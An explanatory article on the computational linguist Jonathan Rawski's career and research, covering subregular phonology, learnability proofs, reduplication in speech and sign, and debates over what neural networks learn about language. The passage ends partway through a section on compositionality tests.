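# Jonathan Rawski: career, research and part in the debate over language models

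## Who is Jonathan Rawski, and what does a mathematical linguist do?

Jonathan Rawski is a mathematical and computational linguist at San José State University in California. Rawski studies the kinds of patterns found in human languages and how children can work out a language's rules from the small, messy sample they hear. Since 2019 Rawski has also argued in print about neural networks, and holds that language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, explain nothing about human language.

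Most linguists gather words and sentences and infer the rules behind them. A mathematical linguist can instead start with an exact description of some kind of rule system, then prove what such a system can produce and whether a learner could find it from examples. In San José State University's *Episode 1*, a podcast interview with the host Vincent del Casino, Rawski compares these two approaches to a physicist's choice between running experiments and asking how a system could work in principle, and adds that linguists try to do both. The mathematics mostly concerns strings of symbols and simple machines. Rawski points out that the study of language also gave mathematics a new field, formal language theory.

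### Education and posts

Rawski entered university as an economics major, hoping to apply mathematics to social issues, but soon found economics unappealing and was drawn to linguistics by a course in it. Rawski recalls being attracted less to the tidy answers that undergraduates get than to the problems underneath them, such as how linguists should build their theories and how the mind represents language. Rawski's master's degree was in cognitive science, the study of thinking as a process that one can describe step by step. Rawski calls language "a shadow cast by human cognition", and linguists use it to infer how the mind works.

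Rawski earned a doctorate at Stony Brook University in New York. While there, Rawski belonged to both the Department of Linguistics and the Institute for Advanced Computational Science, according to the *People* page of the university's computational linguistics lab. The page lists Rawski's research areas as computational phonology (phonology is the study of sound patterns), learnability and computational neuroscience.

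Rawski finished in 2021 and moved that autumn to a tenure-track post at San José State University. Announcing the appointment, Stony Brook University described the research as showing how mathematical structure in language can simplify the problem of learning it, and said Rawski would develop a master's programme in computational linguistics at San José State. A San José State flier lists Rawski as the university's Computational Linguistics Coordinator. In Stony Brook's alumni profile, *Jonathan Rawski*, Rawski described the job as teaching general and computational linguistics, university service and research, and advised future students to work hard only on things that matter to them.

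The podcast interview, from after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, introduces Rawski as an assistant professor, and del Casino mentions a semester at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rawski was still at San José State in October 2025, according to the affiliation listed in a paper Rawski co-wrote, *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025).

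### Heinz's programme at Stony Brook

Much of Rawski's work belongs to a line of research that Jeffrey Heinz leads at Stony Brook. Heinz earned a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2007, spent ten years at the University of Delaware and moved to Stony Brook in 2017, with appointments in the department and institute where Rawski was a student. That year the Linguistic Society of America gave Heinz its Early Career Award for computational work on language learning.

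Researchers first sort the sound patterns that linguists have described in the world's languages by how much computing power each one needs. For each class, they then try to prove whether some procedure can learn every pattern in it from examples. Heinz describes the research in nearly the same terms, and adds a third concern, what the classes mean for patterns in language and outside it.

This work rests on the hypothesis that the sound patterns of real languages fall into a few small classes. If they do, a child doesn't have to search through every pattern that a computer could produce, and the limits on the patterns help explain how children learn them. A single well-documented pattern outside the proposed class would force linguists to enlarge the class and redo the proofs about learning.

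Several of Rawski's fellow students worked on the same material. Alëna Aksënova studied the complexity of sound and word-building patterns and wrote a software tool for handling them. The *Jonathan Rawski* page of the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in computational linguistics, lists joint papers with Heinz and with Hossep Dolatian, another student in the group. Rawski and Heinz have continued to write together since his doctorate. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026), a reply to critics of the pair's article on language models, answers a commentary by Rawski and Heinz, among others.

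### Grammars, strings and machines

In this literature, a **grammar** is a finite system of rules in a speaker's mind. One rule of English lets a whole sentence follow a verb like "thinks", so a speaker can turn "it rained" into "Ana thinks it rained", then "Ben says Ana thinks it rained", and so on without end, including sentences nobody has heard. Rawski treats the grammar as the central object of linguistics and regards "a language", in the everyday sense of English or Thai, as a by-product that is hard to define.

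Proofs about language need exact definitions, so mathematical linguists work with **formal languages**, which are precisely defined sets of strings of symbols. Suppose the only symbols are C for a consonant sound and V for a vowel sound, and the language contains every string without two Vs in a row. Then "tap" (CVC) and "alto" (VCCV) are in the language, but "chaos" (CVVC) is not. The example is artificial, but many real languages do avoid adjacent vowels.

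A **finite-state machine** can check membership in this set. Yang and colleagues give the standard definition: an alphabet, a finite set of states, a starting state, and a rule that fixes the next state from the present state and the symbol just read. Some of the states count as "accept". The vowel language needs three states:

- the last sound was not a vowel (the machine also starts here);
- the last sound was a vowel;
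- two vowels have already occurred in a row.

Only the third state rejects, and the machine never leaves that state once it enters. When the machine reads "chaos", it stays in its starting state at the first consonant, moves to the vowel state at the "a", and moves to the rejecting state at the "o".

If the machine also writes symbols as it reads, it is a transducer. Many British speakers put an "r" sound between the first two words of "law and order". A transducer could add this "r" with very little memory, because it has to store only the last sound it read.

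Rawski gives the example of a language whose sentences must have an even number of nouns, a pattern that human languages do not seem to contain. "Dogs chase cats" would be grammatical and "dogs bark" would not. A finite-state machine needs only two states to recognize this language, one for an even number of nouns so far and one for an odd number, and it switches between them at every noun.

That is one state fewer than the ban on adjacent vowels needed. So if the even-noun language is in some sense stranger than that ban, the number of states is the wrong way to measure strangeness.

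### What makes a pattern subregular

A better measure is how much of the string one has to look at at once. One can enforce the vowel rule by sliding a window two sounds wide along the word and rejecting the word if the window ever shows VV. No window of fixed width can enforce the even-noun rule. For example, a window three words wide shows the same three views of a string of three nouns and a string of four: the beginning followed by two nouns, three nouns, and two nouns followed by the end. Anyone relying on those views must accept both strings or reject both, though only one has an even number of nouns. A wider window fails on longer strings for the same reason.

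Mathematicians call the patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise regular. A **subregular pattern** is simpler than the most complex of these. Window patterns form one of the smallest subregular classes. The largest of the familiar ones consists of the patterns that a "counter-free" machine can recognise, and Yang and colleagues define that term precisely. Write δ\*(q, w) for the state that the machine reaches if it starts in state q and reads the string w, and write wᵏ for w repeated k times. The machine is counter-free if there is some number k such that, for every state q and every string w,

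δ\*(q, wᵏ) = δ\*(q, wᵏ⁺¹).

This means that after enough repetitions of anything, one more makes no difference. The vowel machine passes with k = 2. The even-noun machine fails for every k, because when w is a single noun, k nouns and k + 1 nouns leave the machine in opposite states.

Computer scientists call the even-number pattern PARITY. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) lists it in a table of finite-state languages as "not star-free", which means it falls outside the counter-free class.

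### What a learner needs

At the start of *Transformers as Transducers* (2024), Rawski and his co-authors distinguish expressivity, which concerns the functions a system can compute, from **learnability**, which concerns the functions it can learn from examples. Researchers in Heinz's tradition hold learnability to a strict standard. They specify a procedure and a kind of data, then prove that the procedure always arrives at the right grammar.

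This can be done by hand for the vowel language. Let a grammar be a list of permitted pairs of neighbours, where the beginning and end of a word also count as neighbours. Each grammar allows or forbids eight pairs: C or V at the beginning of a word, C or V at the end, and CC, CV, VC and VV within it. That makes 2⁸ = 256 possible grammars, which form the learner's **hypothesis space**, the set of grammars it can consider. None of them describes the even-number pattern, so this learner could not arrive at that pattern from any amount of data.

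The procedure starts with an empty list and adds every pair that turns up. "Tap" supplies four pairs, and only 16 of the 256 grammars permit all four. "Alto" supplies three more, which leaves two grammars. One permits VV and the other forbids it, and both fit everything heard so far. The procedure selects the stricter one because it adds only pairs that have turned up. That preference is an **inductive bias**, which is anything that makes a learner favour some generalisations over others that fit the same data. The restriction to 256 grammars is also an inductive bias, and is the kind Rawski mostly has in mind. He notes that linguists call such a restriction universal grammar, a general form that every hypothesis must take.

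The stricter guess is also safer. If the language does allow two vowels in a row, the learner will eventually hear a word like "chaos" and can correct the mistake. A learner who started with the more generous guess in a language that forbids VV would never hear a word that contradicted it.

So two words are enough to determine a language with infinitely many words. But the guarantee holds only for the stated kind of data. Children hear many slips of the tongue, and a single slip with two vowels in a row would permanently add VV to the list.

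A **language model** differs from all of these grammars. Yang and colleagues contrast a recogniser, which takes a whole string and accepts or rejects it, with a language model, which takes the beginning of a string and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. After "the dogs", a good model of English gives "bark" a much higher probability than "barks". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of each word in turn and of stopping after the last one. If a model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "bark" 0.1 after it and a stop 0.5 after that, then "dogs bark" has a probability of 0.0005. A sentence may have a low probability because it is ungrammatical, or only because it is long or about something unusual.

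### Rawski's three questions

When del Casino asked about current work, Rawski named three interests: which languages are possible, how a child selects a grammar, and what changes when people sign a language instead of speaking it.

The even-noun language comes from Rawski's discussion of possible languages. It is easy to describe, but nobody seems to have found one like it. That alone proves little, because there are only about 7,000 languages and a doctoral student can spend five years with a community to collect a modest amount of data. The pattern might be missing by chance, or it might exist in a language that no one has described well. Mathematics could explain its absence if every pattern in human language belonged to some well-defined class and the even-noun pattern did not.

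This kind of argument works better for sound patterns than for sentences. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, most linguists have held that no finite-state machine can handle clauses nested inside clauses, so a boundary drawn for sounds cannot be applied unchanged to sentences. Rawski speaks cautiously of drawing the boundary "if there is one", and would also like to know whether there are languages that an AI system could learn and a human could not.

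Rawski's account of how children select a grammar starts from how bad their data are. People talk over one another, repeat themselves and make mistakes, and no one tells the child which word is the subject. The toy learner above had an easier task, since it already knew a consonant from a vowel. Yet children everywhere end up with a grammar that covers sentences they have never heard, while a cat that hears much the same speech in the same house does not. Rawski concludes that the child brings a good deal of structure to the task. The comparison with the cat shows that children bring something cats lack, but not whether it is specific to language or part of a broader human talent for finding patterns. People who agree that children bring something extra still disagree about which of these it is.

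In the 1980s, linguists pictured this structure as a switchboard. A child who hears subjects before objects flips a switch, and after enough flips has English or Kinyarwanda. Rawski objects that the number of switches kept growing, and that a given sentence does not show which switches it bears on. Thirty two-way switches allow more than a billion grammars. Rawski wants the set of possible grammars to be organized so that testing one rules out many others at once, as "tap" ruled out 240 of the 256 above. Rawski also wants algorithms that provably find the right grammar under stated conditions, and worked toward both goals in a dissertation and a later learning algorithm.

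Rawski asks whether the computations possible in a language depend on whether it is spoken or signed. Speech reaches the listener as a one-dimensional signal, one sound after another, while a signer has two hands, a face and three dimensions of space. He says in the interview that this difference does affect the computations, and that some things are possible only in sign and others only in speech.

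## How does Rawski's research use structure to explain learning?

Even a very large sample of a language leaves out most of what the language allows. In *Learning with Partially Ordered Representations*, a talk at Stony Brook, Rawski (2018) illustrated this with the Brown corpus, which contains about a million words of English text. About 45% of the different words in it occur exactly once, as do 80% of the two-word sequences and 95% of the three-word sequences. In a talk of the same title, Rawski (2019) added that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ pairs and 10¹² triples. A million-word text contains fewer than a million pairs, so it can include less than 1% of the possible ones.

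Most of the missing pairs are bad English, but many are fine and simply haven't come up. In Rawski's example, speakers can tell that "nine and a half turtles yodeled" is good English and "turtles half nine a the yodeled" is not, though hardly any of them have heard either.

Rawski proposes that words and sounds share properties, and that a learner can use these properties to organise its guesses. The 2018 talk ends with a warning from the psychologist Lila Gleitman that "an observer who notices everything can learn nothing".

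### Sounds as bundles of features

The algorithm behind both talks appears in *Learning with Partially Ordered Representations* (2019), which Rawski wrote with Jane Chandlee, Rémi Eyraud, Jeffrey Heinz and Adam Jardine. Conventional descriptions of strings treat every symbol as unrelated to every other, so "a" and "A" have no more in common than "a" and "Q". Chandlee and colleagues instead describe each symbol by its properties, which linguists call features. English letters then need 27 labels, one for each letter and one for "capital", instead of 52. A grammar that forbids capitals needs one ban instead of 26.

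Speech sounds divide up in the same way. The sounds "z", "b", "d" and "g" are voiced, meaning the vocal cords vibrate, and "s", "p", "t" and "k" are voiceless. Samala, a Native American language of California, allows a word like "hasxintilawas" but not the same word with a final "sh", because "s" cannot come before "sh" in the same word. A grammar written in symbols has to list several forbidden combinations of hissing sounds, while one written in features can simply forbid a hissing sound made at the front of the mouth from coming before one made further back.

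But features also increase the number of possible bans. If a sound can have any combination of n properties, there are 2ⁿ ways to describe one position and (2ⁿ)² ways to describe two in a row. With ten properties, that gives 1,049,600 possible bans of one or two positions, and more than a billion if bans can also cover three. In the abstract for another talk, Stony Brook University's *Rawski on Learning with Partially Ordered Sets*, Rawski describes features as both a problem for the learner and an advantage. The advantage comes from how the possible bans relate to one another.

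### How the search works

Here, a structure is any partial description of a short stretch of sound, such as "a voiced sound" or "a voiced sound followed by a 't'". Some structures contain others. For example, "z" is a more specific version of "voiced sound", because every "z" is voiced. Other structures, such as "voiced sound" and "hissing sound", are unrelated, since neither contains the other. Mathematicians call this arrangement a partial order, hence the paper's title.

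The order allows two inferences. If a structure occurs in the data, everything more general than it occurs too. If a grammar forbids a structure, it also forbids everything more specific. The algorithm takes a list of grammatical words and a maximum length for bans, then works from the general to the specific:

1. Start with the empty structure, which every word contains.
2. Take the next structure in the queue and check whether it occurs anywhere in the data.
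3. If it does, add its slightly more specific versions to the queue. Each has an extra property at some position, or an extra blank position at one end.
4. If it does not, add it to the grammar as a ban, and discard every candidate that contains it.
5. Stop when the queue is empty.

The fourth step saves work because, if no voiced sound ever comes before a voiceless one, there is no need to check "z" before "s" or "d" before "t".

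### An example with four sounds

Suppose a toy language has the sounds "s", "z", "t" and "d", and the learner perceives two features of each sound, whether it is voiced and whether it hisses. "Z" has both features, "s" only hisses, "d" is only voiced, and "t" has neither feature.

A description of one position can say that voicing is present, say that it is absent, or leave it out, and the same goes for hissing. That makes 3 × 3 = 9 descriptions, including the blank one. Two neighbouring positions have 9 × 9 = 81 descriptions. With the empty structure, the learner has 1 + 9 + 81 = 91 candidates.

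The learner first receives the single word "sstts", which contains every voiceless pair but no voiced sound. It reaches "voiced sound" early, doesn't find it in the word and bans it. That rules out "z", "d" and the 45 pairs that have a voiced sound in either position, so the learner doesn't check those 47 candidates.

The search goes further when it runs again with a second word, "zzddz", because this time voiced sounds occur. It finds that a voiced sound never comes before a voiceless one, nor a voiceless sound before a voiced one. Each of these two bans covers nine pair descriptions, including its own, so each saves eight checks.

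| Candidates | After "sstts" | After "sstts" and "zzddz" |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the data | 43 | 73 |
| Banned | 1 | 2 |
| Never checked | 47 | 16 |

The final grammar requires neighbouring sounds to agree in voicing. It does this with two bans, where a grammar written in symbols would need eight, one for each forbidden pair. The saving in work is smaller, at 16 of 91 checks, and there would be no saving for a language with only narrow bans.

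A slip of the tongue has a limited effect here. If someone once says "zs", the learner can no longer ban all voiced sounds before voiceless ones. It instead uses two narrower bans, against "d" before any voiceless sound and against any voiced sound before "t". Those still exclude "ds", "dt" and "zt", so "zs" is the only wrong sequence the learner accepts, though it accepts it permanently.

### The guarantee and its cost

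Chandlee and colleagues prove that the algorithm works for any finite sample from a language that such bans can define. The grammar it returns accepts all the data and otherwise accepts as little as a grammar of this kind can. Its bans are also as general as possible, and the phrase "the most general grammar" in the paper's abstract refers to this property.

In the worst case, the running time is exponential. This happens when the forbidden structures are all as specific as possible, so the learner has to check everything else first. Chandlee and colleagues expect real data to require less searching. If only a small share of the possible structures ever occurs, the learner should find the forbidden ones early, and sparse data would make it faster. They left open which conditions guarantee this.

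A fast search can still generalise badly. If "ssts" replaces "sstts" in the learner's data, the pairs "ss", "st" and "ts" still occur, but "tt" never does. The learner will then ban "tt", even though it allows every other voiceless pair, because the smallest language that fits the data excludes "tt". A plain list of the pairs in the data, with no features, would accept exactly the same words. The features make the grammar shorter and the search faster, but here they don't help the learner generalise any further than the list does.

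The learner would generalise further if it perceived fewer features. A learner that perceived voicing but ignored hissing would accept "tt" after hearing "ss", and could learn the whole agreement rule from "ss" and "zz". Likewise, a learner whose grammars can mention individual words will ban "turtles yodeled" until it hears that phrase, while one that perceives only nouns and verbs will accept it after hearing any noun before a verb. Generalisation therefore depends mostly on the choice of features, which the algorithm takes as given.

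Rawski planned to try the algorithm on real languages. The timetable in the 2018 talk set aside February and March 2019 for a Quechua corpus, and April and May for a comparison with deep neural networks and the UCLA Maximum Entropy Learner, a statistical program that gives each ban a numerical weight. In July 2019 he still listed implementation, testing and comparison as goals, and only the proof of correctness as done.

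### Why languages might favour simple patterns

Rawski's 2021 dissertation is titled *Structure and Learning in Natural Language*, according to Stony Brook University's *Ph.D. Recipients* page. Lambert, Rawski and Heinz (2021) examine the connection between structure and learning in *Typology emerges from simplicity in representations and learning*, asking whether limits on a learner's memory could explain which sound patterns languages have. Dakotah Lambert was then another doctoral student at Stony Brook.

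They compare four learners that receive the same words but store different information about them. Suppose each learner receives the word "aaaab" and processes it in windows two symbols wide.

- Algorithm I ignores any word longer than its window, so it stores nothing. From shorter words it learns what every word must contain at least one of, such as a stressed syllable.
- Algorithm II stores the pairs "aa" and "ab", much as the learner of the vowel rule did.
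- Algorithm III stores the fact that "aa" and "ab" occurred together. It can learn that a word may contain "st" or "ts" but not both.
- Algorithm IV also counts, up to some limit. It can learn that a word may contain "st" only once.

Making the extra distinctions takes much more memory. A language with 30 sounds, roughly the average, has 30² = 900 possible pairs, and Algorithm II never has to store more than that. Algorithm III may have to store any of the 2⁹⁰⁰ sets of pairs, a number with 271 digits. Lambert and colleagues conclude that Algorithms III and IV need more resources than a learner has, and predict that the first two can learn human sound patterns.

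Their best evidence is about stress. In an earlier analysis of more than a hundred stress patterns from the StressTyp2 database, Lambert and James Rogers found that combinations of rules learnable by Algorithms I and II could describe every one. In Chuvash, a language of Russia, stress falls on the last heavy syllable of a word, or on the first syllable if none is heavy. (Heavy syllables are typically those with a long vowel or a final consonant.) A few simple conditions are enough to describe this pattern, even though it seems to require a search through the whole word: no heavy syllable may follow the stress, no stressed light syllable may follow another syllable, and every word must have exactly one stress. Algorithm II can learn the bans, including the ban on a second stress, if its windows skip over intervening syllables, and Algorithm I can learn that every word needs a stress.

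The stress survey supports the prediction, but the memory argument for it is weaker than the 271 digits make it seem. Those figures are for the largest grammar a learner might need. A child who used Algorithm III to learn a simpler language would store only the sets they encountered, and could stay far below that limit.

Lambert and colleagues themselves point out another limit, which is speed. A learner of the Samala rule has to track sounds that may be far apart, and a ten-sound word contains 45 pairs at any distance but only 9 pairs of neighbours. The learner could track only neighbours if the Samala rule were the language's only rule. Deleting sounds from a good word would then always leave a good word, so any two sounds that may occur apart would eventually appear side by side. This shortcut can fail when the language has other rules. If consonants and vowels must also alternate, "ss"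 never occurs, and the learner wrongly forbids "sasa". Real languages have many rules at once, so a learner will often need one of the slower methods.

The same learners work on strings and on any other representation that can be cut into pieces, including the branching trees that linguists draw for sentences. Luganda, a language of Uganda, forbids a low tone between two high ones. In a plain string, consonants separate the tones, but if the representation puts tones on their own line, the forbidden sequence is three adjacent tones. Lambert and colleagues suggest that people might always use the same learning method and vary the representation. As with the 2019 algorithm, the learner then needs the right representation before it starts, but a child hears a sentence as a string of words and has to work out the tree.

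### Copying words

Many languages copy all or part of a word to change its meaning, which linguists call reduplication. In Indonesian, "buku" means "book" and "buku-buku" means "books". Reduplication seems to be a serious problem for the view that finite-state machines can handle word-building. To recognise that a string is a word repeated, a machine has to store the first half while it reads the second, and the first half can be any length.

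Producing the copy is much easier. Dolatian and Heinz (2020), in *Computing and classifying reduplication with 2-way finite-state transducers*, use a transducer that can move backwards as well as forwards. It reads "buku" and writes it out, returns to the beginning, then reads and writes it again. It doesn't have to store the word because it can reread the input. Such machines compute what mathematicians call regular functions. The output of a regular function can grow only in proportion to its input, and the number of copies cannot depend on the word's length.

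Rawski, Hossep Dolatian, Heinz and the linguist Eric Raimy applied this distinction to linguists' theories in *Regular and polyregular theories of reduplication* (2023). They found that reduplication needs only regular functions, but that several theories of it require a more powerful class, the polyregular functions. Suppose a theory attaches a row of identical marks to a word and makes one copy for each mark. "Buku" with three marks is seven symbols long and produces the original plus three copies, or 16 letters. An eight-letter word with six marks is twice as long but produces 56 letters, more than three times as many. A theory that powerful could also copy a word once for every sound in it, which is not how reduplication works. Dolatian and Raimy had already found in *Evaluating Precedence-Based Phonology* (2020) that Raimy's own theory is more powerful than the copying it describes,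 because it has to count.

The result is about producing copies, but listeners also have to recognise them. *On regular copying languages* (2023) models the sets of words that copying creates, which requires adding to a finite-state machine an unlimited memory that releases symbols in the order they arrived. So whether reduplication counts as simple depends partly on whether one considers the speaker or the listener. Rawski also used reduplication to test neural networks.

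### Speech and sign

Many phonologists would attribute the limits on sound patterns to the mouth and ears rather than to the learner. Sign languages offer a way to check this, because they use neither speech nor hearing. In *Subregular Complexity Across Speech and Sign*, Rawski argued that signed processes belong to the same complexity class as spoken ones, which would be odd if the class came from the vocal tract.

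Sign languages may have few processes to compare with those of speech. The English plural ending sounds like "s" in "cats" and "z" in "dogs", and rules for such variants make up much of spoken phonology. Van der Hulst and van der Kooij (2021), in *Sign language phonology*, argue that sign languages do not seem to have rules of this type. They are making a general argument, not replying to Rawski, but if they are right, we can learn little about these rules from a match between speech and sign.

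Reduplication is a better place to look, since sign languages use it more than spoken languages do. In *Regular Reduplication Across Modalities*, Li and Rawski (2024) study a kind that spoken languages lack. A signer of American Sign Language can repeat the verb "give" in one way to mean giving to each person, and in another to mean giving over and over. The signer can also nest one repetition inside the other to mean giving to each person over and over. Copies of copies multiply, so this kind of reduplication looks as if it might go beyond the regular functions.

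Li and Rawski show that nesting one copying process inside another adds no computational power. They represent a sign as a graph, because its handshape, movement and location occur together, and define copying on the graph. Copying twice and then twice again gives four copies, as would a single function that makes four. Nesting adds no power because any fixed series of regular functions is itself a regular function. They take this as support for a single upper limit on the complexity of sound patterns and word-building in both speech and sign.

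The proof holds only if the nesting has a limit. Li and Rawski leave open whether a signer could alternate the two repetitions indefinitely, and cite statistical evidence that signers strongly avoid some combinations. The number of copies also varies. In Sign Language of the Netherlands, a plural normally has three, but signers produce anything from two to five. If there were no limit, the need for a polyregular function would depend on how the meaning enters the computation. A sign that came with one mark for every repetition would need one.

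## What did Rawski's work on neural networks find before the debate over ChatGPT?

Rawski was writing about neural networks by 2019, as a doctoral student and more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. If a network could learn a language this way, without anyone writing grammatical rules into it, perhaps a child could learn one without the built-in structure that Rawski thinks children need. Rawski and Heinz answered this argument in the journal *Language*. Rawski also worked on two experiments that tested what networks learn when the researchers know the exact rule in advance.

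### The exchange with Joe Pater

Joe Pater, a linguist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, started the exchange with *Generative Linguistics and Neural Networks at 60* (2019), which traced the two traditions back to 1957. That year Noam Chomsky published *Syntactic Structures*, which founded generative linguistics, the study of grammars as partly innate systems in the mind. Frank Rosenblatt published a report on the perceptron, an early neural network, the same year. In the 1980s, the two sides argued over whether a network could learn the English past tense without rules. Pater thought the continuing divide was holding both of them back.

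Pater's main complaint about generative linguistics was that it lacked a worked-out theory of learning. A set of innate options doesn't explain how children learn a language unless someone also specifies how they choose among those options. Pater cites a result that shows how much the learning procedure matters. Researchers generated 23 stress systems from one set of options and tested two learning procedures on them. One procedure learned only one system, and the other learned 22.

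Neural networks come with well-developed learning procedures, and Pater concluded that they left the learnability argument for a rich universal grammar "particularly threatened". Pater doubted the need for an innate list of switches or constraints, but expected a successful theory to include a neural component and probably structured representations like those linguists use.

The evidence in the article is mixed, as one of its examples shows. To turn "The bottle that the woman is holding is broken" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. Hartmut Fitz and Franklin Chang found that a network trained only to predict the next word learned the wrong rule. A network that had to produce sentences from their meanings learned the right one, even though it was trained only on simple questions. But the meanings came with their structure already marked, which gave the second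 network some help.

Rawski and Heinz replied in the same volume with *No Free Lunch in Linguistics or Machine Learning* (2019), whose title refers to a theorem about learning. They argued that a network that learns from examples has biases too, and that not knowing what they are is no reason to think it has none.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose a learner must work out which of the words "tap", "alto" and "chaos" belong to an unknown language. Each word is labeled true if it belongs and false if it doesn't, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to label the three words. A teacher reveals the labels of "tap" and "alto", and the learner guesses the label of "chaos". One learner, the copier, always guesses that "chaos" has the same label as "alto", while another, the contrarian, always guesses that it has the opposite label.

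| "tap" | "alto" | "chaos" | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | right | wrong |
| true | true | false | wrong | right |
| true | false | true | wrong | right |
| true | false | false | right | wrong |
| false | true | true | right | wrong |
| false | true | false | wrong | right |
| false | false | true | wrong | right |
| false | false | false | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight labellings, and so is a learner with any other rule. The labellings come in pairs that agree on "tap" and "alto" and disagree on "chaos". A learner sees the same labels for "tap" and "alto" in both members of a pair, so it makes the same guess for "chaos", which is right for only one of them.

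The same pairing works for any number of items. Let f be a true/false labelling of a finite set of items, S the items whose labels the learner has seen, and x an item outside S. If every labelling is equally likely, then for every learner A,

P(A's guess for x equals f(x)) = 1/2.

Under the simplest version of the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner's average performance over all possible tasks is better than random guessing on data it hasn't seen.

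Now suppose that only two labellings ever occur, all true and all false. Given the same data, the copier is always right and the contrarian always wrong, because only the copier's bias suits the task. Likewise, any learner that reliably does better than chance on new sentences must have a bias that suits language. Resnik (2025), in *LLMs Are Biased Because They Are LLMs*, says it is widely recognised that bias, in the neutral sense of a predisposition, is essential to learning.

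The obvious objection is that real tasks are not a random sample of all possible tasks. Twenty words can be labelled in more than a million ways, most of which follow no simple rule. A learner that prefers simple rules will do badly on those labellings, but that doesn't matter if they never come up. Perhaps a child needs only a general preference for simplicity to learn language, and that preference would help with much else too.

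Rawski and Heinz can answer that such a preference is itself a bias, and that someone still has to define "simple". The even-noun language is simpler than the ban on adjacent vowels if "simple" means having fewer states, but the ban is simpler if it means needing a narrower window.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks networks learn from data alone. It is a much weaker objection to Pater, who had already described a recurrent network, the kind that reads a string one symbol at a time, as a very impoverished theory of universal grammar. The theorem doesn't establish how rich the starting point has to be, which was Pater's question, or whether the bias has to be specific to language.

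A later paper, Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (2022), complicates the inference. They point out that these theorems treat a learning algorithm as driven purely by data, so any bias must be inside the algorithm. They argue that many standard algorithms are better understood as depending on a model specified anew for each application. Rawski and Heinz's question remains in a different form, because an engineer can choose a program's model, but linguists dispute where a child's model comes from.

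Rawski and Heinz reused the argument about bias in 2026, against claims about language models. In 2019 the argument also had a practical implication, that researchers should test a network to find out its biases. Linzen (2019), in a reply to Pater that was more favorable to neural networks, suggested that linguists could supply test cases that differ from a network's training examples in known ways. Machine-learning researchers usually use test cases that resemble the training examples. Rawski's experiments used test cases from the mathematics of transducers.

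### Can a network copy words?

Reduplication was already a test case in the older dispute. The psychologist Gary Marcus had argued that copying requires variables, symbols that can stand for anything, like the x in "turn x into xx". Neural networks have no explicit variables, but Prickett, Traylor and Pater found in *Seq2Seq Models with Dropout can Learn Generalizable Reduplication* (2018) that a network could copy syllables containing sounds absent from its training data. The network needed dropout, which switches off random units during training, and the words were all the same length and had only the simplest kind of syllable.

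Rawski and Brandon Prickett both co-wrote *Probing RNN Encoder-Decoder Generalization of Subregular Functions using Reduplication* (Nelson, Dolatian and colleagues, 2020), which reports a harder test using networks with two parts. An encoder reads a word one sound at a time and compresses it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder writes the output from that list. Some of the networks also had attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's record of each sound. The team tried attention with two kinds of recurrent network, a simple one and a gated one that is better at preserving information over long stretches.

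For each copying pattern they generated 10,000 pairs of words and their reduplicated forms, trained the networks on 7,000 and tested them on the other 3,000. A small artificial language had 10 sounds and words of 3 to 9 sounds. A large one had 26 sounds and words of up to 15. When the task was to copy the whole word, the networks got these shares of the unseen words right:

| Network | Small language | Large language |
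|---|---|---|
| Simple, no attention | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gated, no attention | 70.5% | 21.1% |
| Simple, with attention | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Gated, with attention | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Copying only part of a word can be harder to describe. One pattern repeated the first two syllables, so that "tasgatri" became "tasgatasgatri". The data didn't mark where syllables ended or which sounds were vowels, and the networks had to copy the whole word if it had only one or two vowels. Networks with attention still got at least 99% of the unseen words right.

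On Nelson and colleagues' account, the weaker networks could represent the rule but failed because they could not retain enough information about the word. Without attention, a network has to pass everything about the word through one list of numbers, which must hold more when words are longer or the sound inventory is larger. In a simpler task, copying just the first two sounds, the gated network without attention scored almost perfectly when words had 3 to 5 sounds, but only about 60% when they had 3 to 10. This drop disappeared when the network had attention.

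The attention weights also show which input sound the network drew on for each sound it wrote. When it turned "pat" into "papat", it went back to the input "p" for the second "p". A transducer that moves only forwards cannot go back, so it has to write the second "pa" when it reaches the vowel. The network looked more like the two-way transducers that Dolatian and Heinz use for reduplication, which reread the word.

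The resemblance may be limited. A two-way transducer can copy a word of any length, but this experiment tested the networks only on words in the same range of lengths as the training words. *Learning Transductions and Alignments with RNN Seq2seq Models* (2023) later returned to total reduplication and reports that attention helped, but that the networks still failed on data outside their training range. They had learned to copy words like those in their training data, but not the general rule "turn x into xx".

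Both sides of the 2019 exchange can cite these results. With the same training data, a change of design raised the networks' accuracy on the large language from zero to 98.5%, much as Rawski and Heinz would expect. But attention is a general-purpose method that computer scientists developed for machine translation. If it provides the bias needed for copying, that bias is not specific to reduplication, or even to human grammar. Prickett, Traylor and Pater (2022) went further and argued that a network without explicit variables generalises copying about as far as people do.

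A different result favours Rawski's side. Haley and Wilson confirmed that encoder-decoder networks learn the kinds of reduplication found in real languages from modest amounts of data, but also showed that the same networks readily learn many other patterns. A learner this permissive cannot explain why human languages use some patterns and not others. The explanation would have to come from something else, such as a narrower bias in children or the way languages change over time.

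### Randomly built languages

The second experiment concerned compositionality, the property that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. A reader of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" can tell that "slithy toves" are toves that are slithy without knowing either word. Researchers had been testing networks on SCAN, a set of artificial commands in which, for example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. SCAN's creators doubted that networks could generalise compositionally, but another team soon showed that an ordinary network could master the task.

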